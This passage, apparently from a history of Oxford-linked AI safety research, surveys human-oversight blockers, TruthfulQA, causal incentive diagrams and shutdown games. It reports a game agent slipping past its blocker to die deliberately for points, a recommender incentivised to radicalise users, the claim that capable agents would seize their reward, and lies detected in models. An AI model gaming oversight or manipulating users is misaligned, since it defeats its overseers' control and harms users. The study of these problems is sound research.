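| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
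| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (5 per 1,000 frames) | 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with large penalties for catastrophes but no blocking. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them altogether. In Pong this was because an agent met few catastrophes as it improved, and its network gradually forgot what it had learned about them. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and three in ten. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe, even when the group attached it to an agent they had trained to seek them out.

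Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. If the player, a bird fleeing a coyote, dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The group spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. It remained unclear whether an agent with more time to search would find another gap.

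The cost in human time was a more general obstacle. The group estimated it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were that frequent only because the agent was untrained. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the group estimated a year or more. In 2017 the method worked for simple dangers that came up often, and the group acknowledged that it would not scale without agents or blockers that needed far fewer examples.

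### Paying for feedback

One way to save labour is to let the agent decide when it needs a person's judgement. Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper and called it active reinforcement learning. In the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Evans was working on it with Schulze and Clare Lyle. Lyle had joined FHI as a research intern and worked first on AI strategy.

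*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses the example of a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to assess each patient. After 200 patients, two treatments look almost equally good. At some point another assessment isn't worth the money, but standard algorithms don't account for this cost. In active reinforcement learning, every action earns its reward as usual, but the agent sees the reward only if it pays a fee.

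Suppose one slot machine gives a point 20 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and a player loses half a point each time they look at a result. A player who picks at random averages 0.5 points a turn, and one who knows the better machine averages 0.8. Looking at three results uses up 1.5 points, so if that identifies the better machine, the player makes up the loss after five more turns.

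Ordinary Q-learning learns never to look, because looking always lowers the current turn's score. Schulze and Evans had the agent simulate many possible futures before each move, and each simulation included a learner that used whatever it had looked at. On 25 small random problems, their algorithm averaged 60.2 points, against 55.7 for a simple rule of looking on the first few tries of each action. On the longest problem they tested, the algorithm scored 32.9 and the simple rule 42.9, because the agent ran the same number of simulations over a much larger set of possible futures.

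This paper is the best candidate for a joint paper from the group's first three years, but the evidence is not conclusive. Both authors gave their affiliation only as the University of Oxford. Dyson, the appliance manufacturer, supported Schulze's doctorate, so Schulze was very likely in a science or engineering department. Lyle was not an author, but Schulze and Evans credited her with early work on the simple rules and with suggesting one of the test problems.

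The group also tried to save labour by using people's quicker judgements to predict what they would conclude after long thought. Seven authors, four of them interns or other mentees of Evans from 2017 and 2018, published this work as an FHI technical report in 2018.

### TruthfulQA

By 2021 Evans had turned to language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. This training can teach a model to repeat popular mistakes. If most people who write about broken mirrors mention seven years of bad luck, the model learns to predict that a text on the subject will mention it too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called false answers learned this way "imitative falsehoods" and built a test for them, *TruthfulQA*. Stephanie Lin, one of Evans's mentees, gave Oxford as her affiliation, while Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI.

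They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without checking them against the model. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false claims. Since "I have no comment" met that standard, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

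The best model, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human. Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the human's. The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, so it is a rough guide to how people in general would score.

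The finding that attracted most attention concerned size. Larger models usually do better on tests, but here they did worse. With the standard instructions, the four versions of GPT-3 scored as follows (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network):

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
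| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

As the last column shows, the small models were more truthful largely because more of their answers conveyed nothing. The large models made more false statements, but a slightly higher share of their answers were both truthful and informative.

The way the questions were selected could have produced some of this effect, because the largest model had already failed on those 437. But the same trend appeared in a separate family of models that Lin and colleagues had not used for filtering. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions, so odd phrasing is unlikely to have been the main cause.

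The trend did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues reported that newer models did better, including one that could search the web and one that OpenAI had trained on people's preferences between answers. Among the largest models, greater size helped again, though slowly. The original result is therefore best read as a finding about 2021 models trained only to imitate text. Lin and colleagues had predicted that further training would improve truthfulness more than greater size would.

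TruthfulQA has since become less reliable as a test. Many developers used its multiple-choice version, which is easier to mark than written answers. In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6 per cent of the time without seeing the question. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with only two options per question. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw.

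The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that separates its true answers from its false ones, again without using the questions, by six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The AIMS page *TruthfulQA-MC*, part of a Stanford database, still classes the original multiple-choice test as unsaturated, meaning that models have room to improve, but its data come from 150 models on an old leaderboard. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is truthful, though a low one would still be a bad sign.

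## Doctoral students shared by FHI and Yarin Gal's group

Doctoral students stay for years and belong to a department, so they could have given FHI a more lasting link to Oxford's machine learning researchers than the interns in Evans's group at FHI, who stayed only briefly. Such students were most likely to join Yarin Gal's group, OATML. Much of its research concerns uncertainty, particularly how to tell when a neural network's answer is probably wrong. Going by OATML's *Group Members*, about 14 doctoral students joined between 2017 and 2019. At least four of them had worked at FHI or received money from it.

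### FHI's doctoral scholarships

FHI launched its DPhil scholarships in 2018, the year Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures promised the institute up to £13.3 million. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donation was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, though only £6 million was firmly committed at the start.

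The first round offered up to eight awards to students starting in the 2019–20 academic year. The launch notice, the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, invited students from disciplines such as computer science, economics, international relations, mathematics, philosophy and public policy. Winners would receive full funding and an office at FHI, and could join the activities of its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year training scheme for people new to research.

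Candidates first applied to one of the departments by its January deadline. After the department had made its offers, FHI invited recommended candidates to fill in a separate application, so FHI chose among people a department already wanted.

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant for new DPhil positions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements of FHI's proposal, and a revision that October brought it to $939,263. Open Philanthropy did not specify how many positions the grant would fund or in which subjects.

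FHI did not name the winners when it advertised the scheme, so the number in machine learning is uncertain. It must have been small, because the first round had at most eight places and at least six subjects were eligible. Of the students in and around Gal's group discussed here, only Jan Brauner is known to have held one of the scholarships.

### What tied each student to FHI

| Student | Supervisors | Known funders | Connection with FHI |
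|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Farquhar | Gal | – | Former employee |
| Clare Lyle | Gal and Marta Kwiatkowska | Rhodes Scholarship, Open Philanthropy | Former intern |
| Sören Mindermann | Gal and, according to OATML, Allan Dafoe | Oxford and DeepMind | Former researcher, possible co-supervision |
| Jan Brauner | Gal | Cancer Research UK and FHI | Scholarship |
| Mrinank Sharma | Tom Rainforth, Eric Nalisnick and Yee Whye Teh | – | None known, but wrote papers with Brauner and Mindermann |

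In mid-2017 FHI reported that Farquhar, who worked on policy there, was advising on a Finnish government project about pandemic preparedness and geoengineering. He was about to leave for an Oxford DPhil but expected to keep collaborating closely with FHI. His doctorate shows little trace of that collaboration. OATML's page *Sebastian Farquhar* lists Gal as his supervisor and places him in the university's doctoral training centre for cyber security. The FHI scholarships came two years too late for him. In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar named Gal as his only supervisor and thanked him and 19 other colleagues and friends, but did not mention FHI. He named no funder, so the omission of FHI is weak evidence about whether it funded him.

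Mindermann's doctorate comes closest to being co-supervised. He had worked at FHI on the theorem about irrational agents before he joined OATML in 2019. OATML's *Sören Mindermann* lists two supervisors, Gal and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. AI governance, Dafoe's field, was then part of FHI's work. FHI lists his 2018 research agenda among its key papers, and Good Ventures referred to "FHI's Governance of AI program" in announcing its grants. However, the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Soren Mindermann* lists only Gal, so Dafoe may have advised Mindermann without a formal appointment. Even if the appointment was formal, Dafoe specialised in the politics of AI, and the funding came from Oxford and DeepMind.

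Brauner, who trained as a doctor before turning to machine learning, was linked to FHI through funding. OATML's *Jan Brauner* lists Gal as his supervisor and Cancer Research UK and FHI's scholarship programme as his funders. The University of Oxford's *Jan Brauner* describes his project as safe and robust AI for cancer patients, so FHI helped pay for a doctorate whose official subject was medical.

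Sharma was a student in the Department of Statistics. Sharma's home page, *Mrinank Sharma*, lists three supervisors, who all worked in machine learning, but no scholarship, post or affiliation at FHI.

FHI did not always fund the doctoral students affiliated with it. Ondrej Bajgar became an "FHI DPhil affiliate" after two years as a research scholar at the institute, but according to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, a public research council and DeepMind were to fund his doctorate. FHI's main donor, Open Philanthropy, also supported machine learning students directly. OATML's *News* records five-year Open Philanthropy fellowships for Aidan Gomez in 2019 and Lyle in 2020.

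### Avoiding lava in unfamiliar places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019), the clearest joint paper between FHI and OATML, examines whether an agent that has mastered a few training environments will avoid the same dangers in new ones. It did not come from a shared student. Zachary Kenton, a postdoctoral researcher in Gal's group, and Angelos Filos, a doctoral student there, wrote it with Gal and with Evans, who gave FHI as his affiliation.

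Their first environments were five-by-five grids, each with a goal and one square of lava. The agent had 50 moves, and it gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping on the lava. In the harder version, it could at first see only the squares around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of moves on a new grid as an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe. The agent had one attempt at each new grid and could not learn from it.

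They used Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of estimates. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava on new grids, even when they had trained on 1,000 grids. One of two changes that helped was to train nine networks from different random starting points and average their estimates. In one grid, a step left into the lava had the highest estimate in one of the nine networks, but not in the average.

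The other change was a blocker like the one in *Trial without Error*, except that it learned from a record of the agent's own disasters in simulation instead of from a human overseer. If the blocker classified a move as too dangerous, the agent tried its next-best move. This reduced catastrophes further, but with more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than agents without one, possibly because the blocker rejected safe moves.

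Neither the averaging nor a vote between agents helped much in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. They also tried a method that Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had proposed in 2016, which switches off random parts of a network to see how much its predictions vary, but it did worse than an unmodified agent. CoinRun was probably harder than the grids because the character jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and can't change course in mid-air, whereas on the grids the fatal move leads straight into the lava.

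Kenton and colleagues therefore tried to predict catastrophes, so that an agent could call for human help. They computed a warning score

*U* = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are adjustable weights. Suppose that in one situation all five estimates are 4, and in another four of them are 5 and the last is 0. The average is 4 both times, but σ is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the disagreement suggests that the agents are on unfamiliar ground.

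On 1,000 new levels, taking σ into account improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on only ten levels. It helped less when the agents had trained on more levels or when the catastrophe was ten steps away. This limits the method's practical value in CoinRun, because one step before the lava the character is already in the air and a human could not save it. The same warning would be more useful in a task where the danger can be averted until the last moment, such as braking a slow vehicle.

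### Government measures against COVID-19

The shared students' best-known work, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, is unrelated to AI risk. It appeared in *Science* in December 2020. According to OATML's announcement, Mindermann, Brauner and Sharma led the 19 authors, who came from nine universities. Gal was a co-author, as was John Salvatier, who had helped Evans write his online textbook.

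The team recorded when countries, most of them European, introduced measures such as school closures between January and the end of May 2020. They then fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model that linked those dates to each country's counts of cases and deaths. "Hierarchical" means that the model estimates effects for many countries together, so that data from the other countries inform the estimates for a country with little data.

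Models of this kind usually represent the effect of each measure as a change in the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. Each measure multiplies *R* by some factor. If *R* starts at 3, a measure that cuts transmission by 30 per cent and another that cuts it by half reduce it to 3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.05, and the epidemic almost stops growing. Nobody can observe *R* directly, so the model has to infer it from cases and deaths, which follow infections after a delay. It can separate the effects of two measures only if some countries introduced them at different times.

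According to the abstract on OATML's site, three measures each reduced transmission considerably: closing all schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people, and closing businesses that involve face-to-face contact. Adding a stay-at-home order had a comparatively small effect. That estimate covers only what the order added where people already had fewer reasons to go out because schools and shops had shut and groups could no longer meet, so it does not mean that staying at home made little difference.

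These estimates are observational. People also changed their behaviour voluntarily as the news got worse, often in the same weeks as their governments acted, so a model's estimate of the government's effect can easily include these voluntary changes. The students examined this kind of problem in a companion paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Sharma, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues compared four ways of structuring such a model and found that some gave much more stable estimates than others.

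They also repeated the analysis for Europe's second wave, covering 17 types of measure in 114 areas of seven countries. The combined effect was smaller than in the first half of 2020, and the team attributed much of the difference to safety measures and precautions already in place. First-wave estimates were therefore a poor guide to what the same orders would achieve a few months later. For a study of masks, they used a survey of 20 million people and data from 92 regions. So many people wore masks voluntarily that the date of a legal requirement was a poor indicator of how many people wore them. The team therefore measured mask-wearing itself and found that it reduced transmission.

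The Future of Humanity Institute lists the *Science* paper among its key papers, under biological risk. This is partly justified, since the institute helped fund the first author and pandemics were one of its main subjects. Gal, Brauner, Mindermann and Sharma won a university prize for the work's social impact in 2022. But the paper's main contribution is a set of findings about an epidemic, so it is not a technical output as defined earlier. The comparison of model structures fits that definition better.

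### Choosing what to train on

The third study, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022), is ordinary machine learning research. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, including Sharma, Farquhar and Gal, wanted to shorten the time it takes to train a large model, which can be weeks or months. Much of that time is spent on examples that teach the model nothing, because it has already learned them or because their labels are wrong.

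Training usually uses small batches of randomly chosen examples. Mindermann and colleagues instead draw a larger batch, score every example in it and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Ideally, the score would measure how much training on an example reduces the model's errors on a "holdout set", data kept apart from the rest. Computing this directly would mean training the model separately on every candidate, which would take more computation than the selection saves.

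Bayes' rule offers a way round. The amount by which learning one example would help a model to predict the holdout set equals the amount by which learning the holdout set would help it to predict that example. The second quantity is much easier to estimate. Mindermann and colleagues arrive at the score

*L*[*y* | *x*; *D*<sub>t</sub>] − *L*[*y* | *x*; *D*<sub>ho</sub>],

where *x* is the example and *y* its label. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to that label, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The first term is the loss of the model in training, which has seen the data *D*<sub>t</sub>. The second is the loss of another model, which has seen only the holdout set *D*<sub>ho</sub>. They call the second term the irreducible holdout loss and the difference the reducible holdout loss.

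Take four photographs of clothes, with invented probabilities:

| Photograph | Probability of the label, model in training | Probability of the label, holdout model | Loss | Irreducible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain T-shirt, like thousands before it | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| A coat with the label "sock" | 0.02 | 0.025 | 3.91 | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| A bizarre stage costume | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 2.12 | 0.18 |
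| A cardigan that the model takes for a jacket | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

A method that picks the examples with the highest loss would choose the mislabelled coat. In controlled tests, Mindermann and colleagues found that such methods overwhelmingly picked examples with corrupted labels. Their own score ranks the cardigan higher, which the model has not yet learned but could.

The exact derivation requires a second model trained on both the holdout set and the training data so far, so it would need constant updating. Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a small network that they trained once, on the holdout set alone. For their largest experiment, this network trained for 37 times fewer steps than the models it helped to train and reached only 62 per cent accuracy. They reused it for 40 training runs across five types of network.

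That experiment used Clothing-1M, a collection of more than a million images from the web, many with wrong labels. Their method reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random shuffling, and its final accuracy was 2 per cent higher. It also sped up training on the six other datasets, two of which were text.

The saving in computation is smaller than 18-fold because the model must score every example in the larger batch. If that batch is ten times the size of the small one, the paper's formula implies that scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step. Each step therefore takes 4.3 times as much computation as before, so training in 18 times fewer steps takes roughly a quarter of the computation. But scoring is easy to spread over extra machines, so a developer with plenty of them could still save most of the training time.

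A 2021 workshop version with the same title used a small stand-in model to choose the examples for a larger one. Other researchers adapted the score to reinforcement learning in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022), using it to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again.

### Which of these studies were AI safety?

The lava study was AI safety research by any reasonable definition. It concerned agents that behave as intended in training but disastrously afterwards, and ways to bring in a human before that happens. The COVID-19 research served FHI's wider purpose of reducing catastrophic risk, but its scientific interest did not depend on concerns about AI.

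The case for counting reducible holdout loss is weak. The method is just as useful to companies as to university researchers, which undercuts the argument that cheaper training helps academics, including those who work on safety, to keep up. Three of the paper's authors worked at or with Cohere, which builds language models, and in September 2022 Mindermann, Brauner and Muhammed Razzak presented the work to Meta's AI researchers. Someone who believes that AI is advancing too fast to be safe would consider an 18-fold speed-up harmful. Mindermann and colleagues justified the method by the time it saves and made no claim about safety. The paper also does not meet the definition of a joint paper, since none of its authors gave FHI as an affiliation.

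Brauner and Mindermann turned to AI safety towards the end of their doctorates. In 2023 they, Evans, Gal and four others built a lie detector for language models. It works by putting a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model after a suspected lie and feeding the answers into a simple statistical classifier. It does not require the correct answer to the original question or access to the model's internal workings.

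The team trained the classifier only on cases in which they had told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to lie about facts. According to the abstract on OATML's site, the classifier also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, on flattering falsehoods and on lies told in a sales conversation. The result suggests that lying changes a model's later answers in detectable ways, though the models in the 2023 work lied on instruction or in situations the researchers had set up.

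This paper was Evans and Gal's first together since the lava study, and both students had links to FHI and to Gal's group. It is better evidence for the value of shared students than the more famous papers are. It counts as a joint paper only if Evans was affiliated with FHI at the time, because holding a scholarship did not make Brauner a member of FHI's staff.

### Semantic entropy and the question of credit

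Farquhar's doctorate continued OATML's work on uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single number, and the spread of its predictions shows how far to trust them. Nobody can compute these ranges exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate them. Farquhar argued that they should judge an approximation by how useful it is for practical decisions, because its faithfulness to Bayesian theory is almost impossible to assess in advance.

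One common approximation draws every parameter independently from a bell curve. In a network with a million parameters, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every full set of draws lies about 1,000 from the centre, in a thin shell that Farquhar likens to a soap bubble. Training is unstable because the draws are so scattered. He changed the distribution to remove the shell and tested the result on screening retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

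Semantic entropy carries the same interest over to language models. Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it, and Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it into a method for detecting false answers that they published in *Nature* in 2024. The idea is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary in meaning. In its simplest form the measure is

−Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

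where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a painter was born. Four answers are "Paris", three are "In Paris" and three are "The painter was born in Paris". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09, but all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. If four answers are Paris, three are Lyon and three are Marseille, both measures give 1.09, and the model is probably guessing.

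The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both false and arbitrary. It should miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always repeated the superstition about broken mirrors from TruthfulQA, its answers would have a semantic entropy near zero.

The *Nature* paper may not be a product of the tie between FHI and OATML, although detecting unreliable answers is useful for safety and the first author, Farquhar, once worked at FHI. He may have learned there to think of AI as a source of catastrophic risk, and OATML mentions medium- and long-term AI safety among his interests. But he had been active since 2012 in the effective altruism movement, where such concerns are common. His job at FHI was in policy, and he left it seven years before the paper came out. All four authors belonged to Gal's group, which had always studied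 uncertainty.

FHI can reasonably claim to have employed Farquhar, who later did good technical work. But crediting FHI with the paper would imply that an institute deserves credit for whatever its former staff go on to write. By that standard, DeepMind would have a stronger claim, since Farquhar had been on its safety team since 2022.

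## Oxford doctorates on what agents have an incentive to do

Whereas the students in Gal's group trained neural networks and measured the networks' behaviour, two other lines of work by Oxford doctoral students with links to FHI were almost entirely mathematical. Both started from the problem with the parcel robot, that a reward function can give an agent an incentive to behave in unwanted ways, and tried to predict such behaviour before anyone builds the agent. Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond and James Fox did this with diagrams of cause and effect. Michael Cohen studied idealised agents and concluded that sufficiently capable ones would take control of their own reward.

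### Three departments and a loose tie to FHI

| Student | Department | Supervisor | Known funding | Connection with FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | Statistics | Robin Evans | Open Philanthropy | Worked there before his doctorate |
| Lewis Hammond | Computer Science | Unconfirmed | Public research council | None confirmed |
| James Fox | Computer Science | Two members of the department | Public research council | None confirmed |
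| Michael Cohen | Engineering Science | Maike Osborne, very probably | FHI, for a 2020 paper | Counted as staff in Sandberg's history |

Carey's work has the clearest origin at FHI. In his thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussing causal models there in 2019 with Tom Everitt of DeepMind, who became his main collaborator. He also thanks Bostrom for giving him a place to think before his doctorate. But a statistician supervised the thesis, and Open Philanthropy paid for his studies.

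The record of Fox's thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024), lists two supervisors in Computer Science. They were probably Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate, the senior Oxford co-authors on his main paper with Hammond. A doctoral training centre for autonomous machines funded Fox's studies, and ELLIS Oxford's *Michael Osborne* lists Osborne as its director.

Maike Osborne, whose earlier papers appeared under the name Michael A. Osborne, is a professor of machine learning best known for a study of job automation. A library record of Cohen's thesis lists Osborne beside him. Sandberg includes Cohen and Osborne in a list of FHI staff whom the UK Parliament invited to speak. If Osborne was more than loosely affiliated with FHI, Cohen's doctorate came close to co-supervision, with Osborne representing both FHI and machine learning at Oxford. However, Sandberg mentions neither Cohen's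 theory nor the causal work when summarising FHI's research on AI safety, so the institute probably did not see either as central.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on incentives, acknowledges a grant from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), although its five authors listed only DeepMind, Oxford, Toronto and a Canadian institute as their affiliations. The money may have reached the project through CFI's Oxford branch, which Bostrom ran.

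### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables are of three types:

- decisions, which the agent chooses;
- utilities, whose total the agent tries to make as large as possible, and which have no outgoing arrows;
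- structure variables, which cover everything else.

In an influence diagram, an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Analysts had long used these diagrams to help people make decisions, and Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a trained system will do.

One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The designers want it to find posts that suit the user. They do not want it to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the clicks become easier to predict. The arrows are:

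- original opinions → the algorithm's model of those opinions → posts;
- original opinions → influenced opinions;
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks;
- posts → clicks.

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if changing *X* is part of how its decision earns utility. To define this exactly, suppose that the agent makes its best decision, but that *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. Write *U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> for the resulting utility. The incentive exists if, given what the agent has observed, every optimal policy has

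E[*U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub>] ≠ E[*U*]

for some *d*. Suppose the algorithm must choose between a week of calm posts and a week of angry ones, and that angry posts make the user angrier:

| Posts | User's opinions | Clicks per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Unchanged | 10 |
| Angry | Unchanged | 8 |
| Angry | Angrier | 20 |

The best decision is to show angry posts, which earn 20 clicks. If the posts stay angry but the user keeps the opinions they would have had after a calm week, the clicks fall to 8. Most of the benefit therefore comes from changing the user's opinions.

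Nobody needs these numbers to see the danger. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → *X* → … → utility.

One half of the proof shows that the incentive cannot exist without a path from the decision through *X* to the utility, because the agent either cannot change *X* or gains nothing by changing it. The other half constructs, for any diagram with such a path, a set of relationships that produces the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

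In the example, the path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues removed this path by rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. With the numbers above, calm posts now earn more reward, 10 to 8. The remedy fails if the predictions include the effect of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggested training the model to predict the clicks a post would get if the user saw it on its own.

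Removing the incentive doesn't prevent every harm, because a user who liked angry posts from the start would still receive them and might grow angrier as a side effect, without benefiting the algorithm. Carey's thesis adds "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence is useful to the agent.

The definition took several attempts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) discusses "intervention incentives", which exist whenever an agent would gain from being able to set a variable. By that definition, the recommender has an incentive to change the user's original opinions, even though it cannot affect them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that such definitions overstate an agent's incentives, and limits control incentives to variables that the agent's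 decision can affect.

### Responding to race and to a shutdown button

Everitt and colleagues also defined a *response incentive*, which exists on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. Designers want a response incentive on a shutdown button but usually not on a person's race.

Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their school. Race is not an input, but it affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, so every optimal predictor responds to race. An optimal predictor can ignore gender, even though it is an input, because gender has no bearing on grades in this example. The graphical test is to delete the inputs that carry no useful information and then look for a path from the variable to the decision. The obvious remedy, deleting race from the data, would achieve nothing because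 race is not an input. The university could break the path from race by withholding the applicant's school from the predictor, though this would presumably make its predictions less accurate.

For shutdown, Carey and Everitt went beyond single incentives. They described a family of "shutdown games" and found three conditions that together guarantee that an AI system does not harm its overseer:

- *obedience*: the system shuts down when told to;
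- *caution*: shutting it down leaves the overseer no worse off, which would not hold if it had first made copies of itself;
- *vigilance*: the overseer gives the instruction whenever leaving the system on would do harm.

Orseau and Armstrong had asked only how interruptions affect learning. An agent that passed their test could still deprive its overseer of the information needed to decide when to interrupt it. Carey left open how to give a system an incentive to supply that information.

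He acknowledges several limits of the diagrams in his thesis. They show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, so a recommender that barely affects opinions looks the same as one that radicalises its users. Using them requires knowing the causal relationships, and most leading AI systems contain no causal model that a designer could read off. The definitions also compare outcomes that cannot both happen, such as one user's clicks with and without a change of opinion, so measuring the strength of an incentive requires extra assumptions.

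Carey found only a handful of practical applications of incentive concepts. In one, Sebastian Farquhar and his colleagues altered a recommender's objective so that it changed users' preferences more slowly, but only in a toy model. Carey advised later researchers to start from a safety problem and use the concepts where they help, instead of developing them first and then looking for uses.

### Causal games

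The theorems about incentives assume a single decision, so they cannot describe agents that react to one another. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) gave each agent its own decision and utility variables in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. They built on Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams and required the diagrams' arrows to represent causes. Five of the six authors, including Carey, listed Oxford as their affiliation, and the sixth, Everitt, listed DeepMind.

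Game theorists usually draw a game as a tree that branches at every move and every chance event. With ten yes-or-no variables, the tree can have 1,024 endpoints, while a diagram with one node for each variable needs only ten nodes. The diagram also shows which variables do not affect one another, which can be hard to see in a tree.

Take a company that is considering whether to enter a market, and an established rival that threatens a price war if it does:

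| Outcome | Newcomer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Newcomer enters, price war | −2 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, they share the market | 4 | 5 |

If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out. The two plans then form a Nash equilibrium, because neither company can gain by changing its own plan alone. But the threat is empty, because once the newcomer has entered, the rival earns more by sharing than by carrying out the threat. The standard remedy is to require sensible play in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can stand alone as a game. The rival's decision after entry is a subgame, so this requirement rules out the empty threat.

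Now suppose that the newcomer's money comes either from a bank or from its founder's savings, and that the rival doesn't know which. In the tree, the rival's decision now appears at two points that the rival cannot tell apart. A subgame in a tree has to start from a single point, so the decision no longer forms a subgame, and the check no longer rules out the empty threat. The source of the money doesn't affect the rival's profit once the newcomer has entered, so in the diagram the decision still forms a subgame and the check still rules out the threat.

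Stricter tests would remove this threat from the tree as well. But dividing a game into smaller parts also saves computation, and Fox reports that it can make finding an equilibrium exponentially faster in the best case.

Researchers can also use causal games to answer questions about interventions, which ordinary game trees leave implicit. Suppose a contract forces the rival to cut its prices if anyone enters. If the newcomer knows about the contract beforehand, it can adapt by staying out, and earns nothing. If it finds out only after entering, it loses 2. Hammond and colleagues represent this difference by adding a variable for each agent's decision rule, with arrows to show which rules depend on which others and on the structure of the game.

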